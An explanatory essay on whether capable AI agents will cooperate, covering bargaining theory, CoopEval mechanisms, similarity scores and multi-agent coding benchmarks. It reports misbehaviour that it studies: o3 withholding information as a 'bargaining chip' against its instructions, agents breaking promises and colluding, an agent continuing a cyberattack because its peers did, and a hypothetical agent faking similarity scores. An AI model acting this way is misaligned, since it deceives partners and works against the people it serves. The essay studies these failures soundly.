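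Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive economy. Critch feared that organisations interested only in growth would quickly overtake those with other values. Christiano expected this to happen very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one party saves 95%, that party's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%.

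Others in the thread sided with Christiano. Carl Shulman argued that a few great powers control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of coming disaster. He thought decent alignment of each system with its principal would remove most of the risk. Vanessa Kosoy granted that agents aligned with different users might still waste value they could have shared, but found it plausible that aligned agents could design agents that cooperate.

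The two main disputants, Christiano and Critch, both held moderate positions. Christiano wrote that "an aligned system isn't automatically successful at bargaining", and he agreed that some AI work aimed at cooperation was worthwhile. He expected reasonably aligned systems to coordinate much as people do, which does not guarantee that coordination will go well. Critch wasn't asking anyone to abandon alignment, but he insisted that it "isn't the only game in town". They disagreed about where the next researcher would do the most good. Critch gave at least a 10% chance of a race between cultures causing human extinction this century, and at most a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal judgements, and the thread contains no experiments that could settle them.

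### Why rational agents can still fight

Political scientists had faced the same puzzle with states. War is destructive, so before any war there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. A side may know something it can't credibly reveal, or it may be unable to commit to a deal it will later want to break. The thing in dispute may also be impossible to divide, though Fearon thought this less important. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton et al., 2022) applies the puzzle to AI.

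A small bargaining problem shows how private information does this. Agents A and B must divide 100. A makes one offer, and if B refuses, they fight and each loses 10. Before subtracting that loss, B expects to get 80 from a fight if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. A strong B therefore rejects any offer below 70, and a weak B rejects any offer below 30. B knows whether it is strong, but A knows only that there is a 30% chance that it is.

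| A's offer to B | If B is weak (70% likely) | If B is strong (30% likely) | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts, A keeps 30 | B accepts, A keeps 30 | 30 |
| 30 | B accepts, A keeps 70 | They fight, A ends with 10 | 52 |

A does much better on average with the low offer, even though it brings a 30% chance of a fight that destroys 20. If *p* is the probability that B is strong, the low offer pays whenever

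$$70(1-p) + 10p > 30,$$

that is, whenever *p* is below two thirds.

Neither agent has made a mistake here, and neither has betrayed its principal. When B turns out to be strong, the fight leaves B with 70 and A with 10, and both would have preferred a settlement that gave B 80 and A 20. B can't get that settlement by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement in the hope of getting 70 instead of 30. A could honestly tell its principal that there was a 30% chance of a fight, but the principal would still tell it to go ahead, because it wants the higher average payoff.

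Making the fight more wasteful helps less than one might expect. If each side loses 30 by fighting, a strong B will settle for 50 and a weak B for 10. Offering 50 is safe and leaves A with 50, but offering 10 is worth 60 to A on average, so A still gambles, with a 30% chance of a fight that destroys 60. If each side loses 50, A plays safe, because a strong B will settle for 30, which leaves A with 70, while offering nothing and risking the fight is worth only 61. This fits Shulman's argument quite well, since he was writing about extinction, where nobody who understands the stakes wants to gamble. It is less reassuring about the ordinary losses that most cooperation benchmarks measure, because there a calculated risk can be worth taking.

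### What would remove the fight

If B could prove its strength, A would offer 70 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and nobody would fight. A's average would rise from 52 to 58. But a strong B would get 70 with or without the proof, so it has no reason to open its records, and some reason not to if they also reveal its weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make disclosure conditional. In this example, B might reveal its strength only if A had already committed to giving a strong B 72. Both would gain, since B would get 72 instead of 70 and A would keep 28 instead of the 10 it gets from fighting.

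Software agents have an advantage over governments here because they can hand over copies of themselves for inspection. The other side must still verify that the copy matches the agent it is dealing with, and more capable agents may be better at both faking copies and detecting fakes. Clifton and colleagues expect two obstacles to remain even for very capable systems. Some proofs and commitments may be too hard to compute, and adopting the technology that makes them possible may be dangerous early in a contest.

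Greater capability might also let A work out B's strength on its own. Suppose A has a test that is right 80% of the time, whichever type B is. When the result is "strong", the chance that B really is strong is 63%, still below two thirds, so A still makes the low offer and they fight as often as before. With a 90% accurate test, that chance rises to 79%, and A raises its offer whenever the result is "strong". They then fight only when the test misses a strong B, which happens 3% of the time. Improving the test from 80% to 90% accuracy therefore prevents nine fights in ten, although reaching 80% prevented none. If B gets better at bluffing at the same rate, A's test may never become that accurate.

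Commitment problems can cause a fight even when there are no secrets. Suppose A and B both know that B is weak now and will be strong next year, and the 100 arrives only then. If A fights now, it can expect 50 and B can expect 30. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 60 and B 40. But next year a strong B could reopen the deal and hold out for at least 70, leaving A with 30 at most, so A fights now. A contract that B can't escape would prevent this. Skilled agents can draft such a contract, but they also need a court, an escrow account or some other way to enforce it, and intelligence alone doesn't provide one. The ability to commit can also cause fights, since two agents that have each irrevocably demanded 60 of the 100 will fight.

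Indivisible stakes are easier to deal with. If only one of two evenly matched agents can have a prize worth 100, each expects 40 from fighting over it and 50 from a coin toss. Software can run a toss that both agents can verify, although someone still has to make the loser abide by the result.

None of these remedies works on an agent that actively wants to harm its rival, and better alignment is the natural remedy for that. Clifton and colleagues agree that alignment would address many causes of conflict and that aligned assistants may one day do much of the research on cooperation, and they advise leaving to those assistants whatever can wait. But they worry that an aligned agent might bargain badly, or misunderstand how its principal would want it to bargain, and make an irreversible commitment before anyone consults the principal. In the 2021 thread, one commenter described a war starting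 this way, between military systems that mean well but are overconfident about their skill. Shulman doubted that people would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent, or that AI so powerful would be so bad at forecasting the risk. His answer depends on bargaining skill improving roughly as fast as other skills.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers can't safely leave bargaining failure to AI systems, and are better placed than those systems to prevent it. The bargaining problem suggests that timing is one reason. Before anyone knows how strong B will be, the two developers could agree to a fixed split of 55 for A and 45 for B. Without that agreement, A would make its low offer, which is worth 52 to A and 42 to B on average, so both developers should sign. Once B exists and knows that it is strong, it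 expects 70 from a fight and will refuse 45.

### What experiments should find if the view is right

If this view is right, cooperation failures should decrease as models improve. They should decrease first in miscoordination, where agents have nothing to hide from each other, and next in mixed-motive tests that let agents talk, prove what they know and sign enforceable contracts. If strong, well-aligned models still missed a large part of the gains available from cooperation in such tests, that would be strong evidence against the view. Later experiments that compare weaker and stronger models provide direct evidence on this.

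Tests are harder to interpret when B has no way to prove its strength and A has no way to bind itself to an offer. In the bargaining problem, a perfectly rational A starts a fight 30% of the time, while a naive model that always offers 70 because 70 sounds fair never does. Replacing the naive model with a better strategist would therefore increase conflict, and both sides of the argument could explain that result, since Fearon's account predicts it and Christiano never claimed that alignment makes an agent good at bargaining. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to run the same models again with both tools available and see whether the stronger models use them.

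## The view that tests should target agent properties or the rules around agents

A cooperation score depends on both the agents' traits and the rules they play under. In the bargaining problem, a fight could start because A is reckless or because B has no way to prove its strength, and the score would look the same. Two proposals from researchers linked to the Cooperative AI Foundation would separate these two factors. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli proposes measuring agents' traits one at a time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agents the same and compares different rules.

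### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli doubts that we would learn much about how advanced agents will behave from more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Simple games are easy to score but hard to generalise from, and complicated games make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. A model's choices shift with the wording of the scenario, and its training data probably includes the classic games. Many agents pursue goals so poorly that a developer could mistake incompetence for goodwill. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

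The objection about incompetence is the most dated. It rests on work from 2024, and the recent models in *CoopEval* defect almost every time in games that reward defection, usually giving their own payoff as a reason. A newer worry is that an agent this strategic may stop cooperating as soon as cooperation no longer benefits it.

Tilli proposes two kinds of research that depend on each other. The first would study how a property of agents changes what happens to a group, and the second would measure how much of that property a given agent has. Her example of the first is a 2024 result from Piatti and colleagues, who used GovSim, the simulation of shared fisheries and pastures. Agents that considered what would happen if everybody did the same (the universalisation principle) managed their resource more sustainably.

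Asking "what if everybody did this?" might help agents see the danger of overfishing before anyone takes extra fish. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 12 while the others take 10, 48 remain and double to 96, so the extra catch looks almost harmless at first. But if all five take 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40, all of which the agents then catch.

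The GovSim models are old, but the result is the kind Tilli wants because it links a specific agent property to an outcome. A developer would still have to measure how readily its own agent considers the question without being prompted.

Tilli's list has 27 properties in five clusters. It grew out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat.

| Cluster | Examples of what a tester would ask |
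|---|---|
| Basic motives | Will the agent help others at a cost to itself? Does it dislike seeing others do well (spite)? How heavily does it discount the future? |
| Understanding itself and others | Can it predict how another agent will respond? Can it tell who is trustworthy? What does it assume about a stranger? |
| Communication and commitment | Does it keep promises that have become costly? Can it make a believable promise? Can it deceive or threaten effectively? |
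| Norms | Can it work out what the local norms are (normative competence)? Does it follow them? Does it penalise those who break them? |
| Strategy | Does it look for Pareto improvements? Does it pursue goals consistently? How easily can others exploit it? |

Tilli doesn't claim that these properties are good or bad in themselves, because that depends on what else the agent is like and where it works. An agent that always keeps its word makes a good partner, but if it is also willing to threaten people, its threats are more credible. A generous agent is pleasant for its owner's colleagues to deal with, but it can cost its owner money if sellers can exploit it.

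Testing one property at a time lets researchers examine it in many situations. To measure exploitability, for instance, a tester might have a supplier break a small promise and then ask for a large advance payment. The tester could repeat this with a landlord, a contractor and a co-author, varying the wording and difficulty, to see whether the agent stays cautious. Some of these tasks would look like ordinary work, so the agent would find them harder to recognise as tests.

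Simulations are still useful in this scheme for checking predictions. Suppose separate tests find that one model is trustworthy but easy to exploit, while another is guarded and keeps its promises only when watched. Researchers could predict how a group containing both models would split a budget, then run the simulation. If the prediction fails, they have probably measured a property badly or left one out.

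Tilli concedes that her approach may be sensitive to exactly how researchers define the properties. If they overlook or misunderstand an important one, their earlier analysis may become obsolete. She also expects the motives of current models to come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, so measurements of those motives may have little bearing on future agents trained for other purposes. The same problem would affect Prisoner's Dilemma scores just as badly.

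### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues take the perspective of a platform operator who doesn't control the agents that use the platform. Developers can train a model to be generous, and users can ask it to be, but the operator can't rely on either. Generous agents may also earn less than selfish ones and lose customers to them. The researchers therefore look for mechanisms, meaning rules or institutions that change incentives so that a purely selfish agent would choose to cooperate.

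*CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares such mechanisms across four social dilemmas. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pot. Each contributed unit grows to 1.5 and is split equally among all three, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do.

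In the trust game, if an investor invests, its partner can either share the returns, which gives each of them 10, or keep all 20. An investor that expects the partner to keep everything does better by not investing, which earns it 4. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both players receive the lower price, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a player who undercuts to 4 earns 6, and the same reasoning leads from 4 to 3 and then to 2.

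*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It matched these six players in every combination and collected more than 50,000 decisions. It told each model to maximise its own points, so the results measure how well models pursue selfish goals under different rules. They give little evidence of how kind the models are without that instruction.

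In one-shot games with no mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money in about 80% of cases. A few responses from Gemini with reasoning were the only ones to mention trust or the common good as a reason to cooperate.

### How the four mechanisms work

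Under repetition, the same agents play each other over multiple rounds. In *CoopEval*, there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average and no agent knows which round is the last. Agents can see the previous three rounds. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each plan to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. If both keep cooperating, each earns 2 a round, or 10 a game on average. An agent that instead defects from the start earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average, so a selfish agent cooperates.

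In the reputation setup, agents meet a new partner in every round and see a record of that partner's past actions. The researchers tried a short record of the partner's own recent games and a long one that also covered the partner's former partners, their partners, and so on. In theory, the long record helps because it can show whether a partner who once defected was exploiting someone or punishing a cheat.

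Mediation lets an agent delegate its decision to a third party that has already announced how it will act. Each agent proposes a mediator, and the agents vote on the proposals. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of the one that delegates if only one does. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If the other agent doesn't delegate, delegating is no worse than acting alone, because the mediator defects.

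Contracts let agents agree to pay each other depending on what they do. The agents propose and vote on contracts as they do on mediators, then decide whether to accept the winning one. One contract that would make cooperation the better choice requires a lone defector to pay its partner 2, which leaves the defector with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. An agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

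Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a set of rational strategies leads to that outcome under each mechanism. For mechanisms that need further rounds, those rounds must be likely enough. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium.

### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

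The table gives average earnings across the four games on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which users keep moving to whichever models earn the most. The two reputation schemes have no entry there because the method doesn't work with constantly changing partners.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch to better earners |
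|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mechanisms that are equally good in theory performed very differently in practice. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the difference may depend on how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas an agent given a reputation record must work out what a stranger's history means and how to respond. In 58% of decisions under reputation, the models' reasoning expressed uncertainty about the other players.

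The models also used the records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which is roughly the opposite of what a reputation system needs. In further runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma with reputation, shorter records improved cooperation. A lower chance of another round did too, although it should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation.

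The ranking is less firm than it looks in the table. Tewolde points out that the team built only one or two versions of each mechanism. Voting probably helped contracts and mediation, because a group could adopt one well-designed proposal even when its other members had proposed poor ones. Agents under the reputation mechanism had no comparable way to agree on what counted as good conduct.

The last column of the table is encouraging about selfish agents. Without a mechanism, users abandon GPT-4o because it cooperates with models that exploit it, and what little cooperation there was disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate well spread. But the simulation only changes the proportions of six existing models. It doesn't include an agent built to exploit the others, the kind that did the damage in *Welfare Diplomacy*, and the researchers leave such agents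 to later work.

The averages also don't show who gained. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. A platform that looked only at the group average of 0.80 would miss the transfer from some principals to others.

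*CoopEval* provides evidence on both sides of the question of whether capable agents will cooperate anyway. The more capable models made better use of the tools. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Yet the same capable models almost always defected when they had no tools. Every player in *CoopEval* also knows all the payoffs, so the benchmark tests whether agents can bind themselves but not how they handle private information, such as B's hidden strength, which caused the fight in the bargaining problem.

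### Telling agents how alike they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tried a mechanism that suits software better than people. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so an agent paired with a copy of itself might reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too.

Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists hold that it should count only what its choice causes. Neither player's choice causes the other's, so on this view an agent should defect even against a copy of itself.

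Take *CoopEval*'s payoffs, and suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability *b* and defects otherwise. By the evidential reasoning, cooperating earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation pays once *b* is above 50%. If the partner instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, defecting earns

$$1 \times b + 3 \times (1-b) = 3 - 2b,$$

and cooperation pays only when *b* is above 75%. The models' written reasoning contained both assumptions about the partner, more often the one in which it defects.

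Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100% before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less as the score rose further, until it was back to never cooperating. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

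Similarity scores ranked among the top three mechanisms the team tested, but the cooperation they produced had a weak basis. It made little difference whether the score came from answers to moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku even responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read each other's reasoning to judge how alike they were, they systematically concluded that they were very similar.

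A dishonest agent could exploit this by making up a similarity score. If a false score of 90% persuades its partner to cooperate, the agent can defect and collect 3 while the partner gets nothing. The mechanism also worked poorly in the public goods game, which has more than two players, and some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the agents instead of similarities. A platform using similarity scores would need to calculate them itself, on tasks that predict how the agents will choose.

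The study also gives Tilli's programme one of its better examples. She had cited a dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues, which measures how language models reason about decision theory, as an example of measuring a property without yet tying it to a result. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning and its refusal to cooperate with a supposed twin plausibly link that property to an outcome. They also show that a rule's success depends on a trait of the agents playing under it.

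### Fixes for groups at work

Games leave out most of what happens when agents do a job together. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (December 2026) examines groups of a few to thousands of agents inside the company. It uses political economy, the study of how societies make collective decisions and govern themselves, to identify five ways a group can do badly even though each member acts sensibly.

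Two of these appeared in the games above. In a tragedy of the commons, members use up a shared resource, and in free riding they leave the effort to others. Coordination failures occur when members' choices conflict, as when two of the lunch agents both press "submit". In an information cascade, members copy those who went before instead of using their own evidence. Rule proliferation is the accumulation of rules, which can itself hinder the group. Anthropic had observed four of the five in its own systems, so most of these failures also occur outside laboratory games.

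An information cascade shows why a rule can matter more than the quality of the agents. Suppose 81 agents must choose between two diagnoses of a software fault, and each has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. If they all vote without seeing each other's answers, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they announce their answers in turn, things go differently. Once the first two agents agree, the third does best to join them whatever its own evidence suggests, and so does everyone after it. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel each other out and the next two agents are in the same position. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability

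$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.49} \approx 0.16.$$

Every agent has reasoned correctly. A rule requiring each agent to write down its answer before reading the others' would have helped, but better motives or more honesty would not.

Anthropic reproduced the failures under controlled conditions and tested remedies taken from the history of human institutions. Its researchers are optimistic that such remedies can fix some of the problems, "at least in the short run". They rightly describe the results as an early hint of which human tools also work for agents.

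Experiments with agents that serve different users suggest that no single remedy works for every problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Group food orders needed a different remedy, so the researchers stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than running them again without the new rule, which would have fixed some of them. Appointing a leader means giving one agent authority over the others, while a message check requires almost no change, so a firm has good reason to find out which of them its own problem needs.

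Whether a rule is enforced or only written in the agents' prompt also matters. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a prompt that banned collusion with an enforced system of governance in a simulated market, using 90 runs for each. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without any rules and in 5.6% of those with enforcement. The ban in the prompt produced no reliable improvement. In this case, the goal was to reduce cooperation among the sellers. Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in using their results because a contract that helps roommates share the cleaning could equally help a cartel divide a market.

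### What a list of properties can miss

Tilli's approach has trouble accounting for the food orders and the cascade, because the remedy involved the order of events rather than any agent's character. A group can also have traits with no counterpart in its members, which is a harder problem for the approach. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form, describes one such trait in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026).

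In his team's experiment, populations of language models played a game that rewarded each agent for picking the same name as its partner. The populations settled on shared names without being told to. They could also develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed one when tested alone.

Other traits appear only when an agent's peers behave badly. Anderson describes an agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack because its peers were doing the same. The closest property on Tilli's list is probably normative compliance, the tendency to follow norms that the agent has identified. But an agent that treats its peers' conduct as the norm could score well on compliance by copying them. Researchers would need to split the property into following good norms and resisting bad ones, and Tilli expects to refine the definitions in this way. She also notes that an agent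 may show a property in one group and not in another.

Testing combinations of properties would add to the work, since 27 properties form 351 pairs. A pair can matter more than either property alone, as with the agent that keeps its word and makes threats. Researchers can't test every pair, so they would have to choose those that theory or past incidents suggest. They would then discover what they had left out mainly through surprises in simulations, which would give simulations a larger role than just checking predictions.

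### Who can impose the rules

Tewolde's approach depends on somebody having the authority to set the rules. *CoopEval* provides that authority through software, which carries out every contract and keeps every mediator to its published plan. Outside the laboratory, contracts need someone to collect the payments, and mediation needs a third party that both sides trust. The mechanisms that scored best are therefore the ones that need the most outside support. Repetition needs less, only that agents meet again and recognise each other, but an agent that can return under a new name can avoid the consequences of its past behaviour.

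In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should study groups of agents as governed systems. Guzman Piedrahita and Jin also worked on *CoopEval*, so this paper isn't independent support for that one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat the institutions that markets of AI agents will need as an open question for economists.

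Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. If he is right, a marketplace could require contracts for every sale within it and still have no recourse when an outside agent cheats one of its members. He would divide powers among several institutions, as markets do. He also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.

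Even a well-run market may treat people unequally. Baronchelli cites a week-long trial in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when the weaker model represented the seller and for $65 when the stronger one did. People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. A rule that every sale must be voluntary would not have closed the price gap.

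Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each set of rules, modelled on the reports that developers publish about their models. The card would state what the mechanism requires, what its designers have proved about it, how it performed and what safety failures they observed. A firm could then see, for example, that a contract scheme requires enforceable payments and that weaker models did poorly under it. Where no one can enforce payments, as on much of the open internet, the firm has to rely instead on choosing an agent that is hard to exploit and good at judging whom to trust.

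## Miscoordination among agents that share a goal

If capable agents will cooperate anyway, the gains should be clearest among agents that share a goal. Their failures are usually mundane. Two agents do the same job while another job goes undone, or one agent doesn't mention a fact the others need. More capable models should waste less effort in these ways. Several experiments published in 2026 offer evidence on whether they do, and one of the most striking results seems to show the opposite.

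### Help that cost nothing

That result comes from the information exchange that Yadav and colleagues ran among ten copies of a model. The researchers tried to remove every reason not to help. Sending a piece of information is free, the sender keeps its own copy, and a public directory lists who holds each of the 100 pieces. The researchers also prompted every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

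Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that hands it in and nothing for the agents that supplied the information. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to requests for information, while one that followed its instructions would answer them all. The agents therefore share a goal only if they adopt the one in the prompt, and the experiment tests whether they do.

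The table shows what share of the maximum of about 204 tasks each group completed, first under the ordinary rules and then under five changes to them.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Software asks | Software answers | Explicit steps | Bonus for sending | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
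| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

Under the ordinary rules, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the ceiling, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. In two columns, software takes over one side of the exchange, which is meant to show why groups fell short. A low score points to withholding when software makes the requests and to incompetence when software answers them.

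By this test, o3 was competent. It reached 95% of the ceiling when software answered requests, but only 15% when software made them. The private notes each agent wrote before acting fit that diagnosis. About 39% of o3's notes contained language of withholding or leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The rules did not call for bargaining, but the prompt included a board showing how much each agent had earned, which may have encouraged the agents to see one another as rivals.

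### Three remedies

The first remedy added three steps to the prompt, telling each agent to ask for everything it needed, send what others asked for, and hand in each task as soon as it could. The second paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent. The third hid from each agent the other agents' earnings, the public notices, and its own earlier notes.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, as one would expect of a model that shares when it is rewarded for sharing. A task can need four pieces from other agents, so the bonuses could total $4,000 on a task worth $10,000, although the researchers call the bonus small.

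Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit steps help models that lack competence, while a bonus helps those that withhold. Only o3 clearly fits the claim about the bonus. They also count GPT-5-mini and o3-mini among the models that withhold, yet both gained more from the steps than from the bonus. The steps include an instruction to send what others ask for, so they may also reduce withholding, and we can't tell from a model's response to them which problem it had. This hardly matters to a developer, since three lines of prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

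Hiding the earnings helped the weaker groups most. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when earnings were hidden, perhaps because it used the public information to follow the group's progress. However, its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

### What eight models can establish

The paper reports that capability does not predict cooperation. Its measure of capability is each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the correlation between that rating and the group's output was 0.16. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around that figure is

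$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(0.16) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{8-3}}\right) \approx -0.61 \text{ to } 0.78.$$

The data are compatible with more capable models doing considerably worse or much better. With only eight models, a correlation would have to be about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a strong relationship. Half the models also come from OpenAI, so the sample amounts to fewer than eight independent cases.

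In the study, o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini at a task where agents lose nothing by cooperating, so we shouldn't infer how well a model cooperates from its general ability. But that is only one pair, and in Google's pair the stronger model did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30%. The study gives little support to the broader claim that ability makes no difference.

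The test that separates cooperation from competence also has a problem. When software took over making requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. If the change had only removed one possible source of error, output should have risen or stayed the same. It is also strange to class o3-mini as a withholder, since it had answered 95% of requests under the ordinary rules.

The detailed figures suggest that the automation changed the job. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini's messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. o3-mini then answered only 77% of requests. It also handed in only 61% of the tasks for which it held all the pieces, down from 95%, and that failure is not withholding. GPT-5-mini's output also halved, even though the share of requests it answered rose from 45% to 65%. Both models may have coped badly with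 so many messages. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained the language of withholding, but the notes came from runs in which its group averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main results, so they may not explain those results either.

The diagnosis of o3 is better supported because its output barely changed when software sent the requests, and both its notes and its response to the bonus suggest withholding. To test the other models properly, an experimenter could have software also submit the finished tasks, and send requests only as often as the agents did on their own.

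The researchers also doubled the group to 20 agents and report that efficiency collapsed, for example from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two figures measure different things. The ten-agent figure is the share of ready tasks that the agents handed in, while the 20-agent figure is the number of finished tasks divided by 400, the ceiling for that group. Measured against the ceiling for each group size, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten.

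### Two agents in one codebase

Programming provides a more realistic test, which researchers have repeated with newer models. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible but require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message its partner at any time. A pair passes if the two sets of changes merge and both features then pass their tests. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

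Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The agents messaged each other often, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise the pass rate. They tended to agree on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they had never discussed the values their code would use.

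The researchers read through 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but ignored it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that adding certain lines will create a conflict, and its partner replies that it will add the complete section, including those lines.

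Khatua and colleagues found that human programmers working under the same constraints solved nine in ten tasks where the agents solved three in ten, so splitting closely connected work doesn't by itself explain the agents' failures. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain the gap either, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

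Later runs give a more mixed picture.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two equal agents | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from a results page that CooperBench (2026) published in May. Two equal agents scored only 4.5 points lower than one, a difference that could be chance with about 650 tasks in each condition. But these agents could share code through git, a tool for tracking and merging versions of a program, while the agents in the original study could only send messages. Since both the model and the tool were better, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

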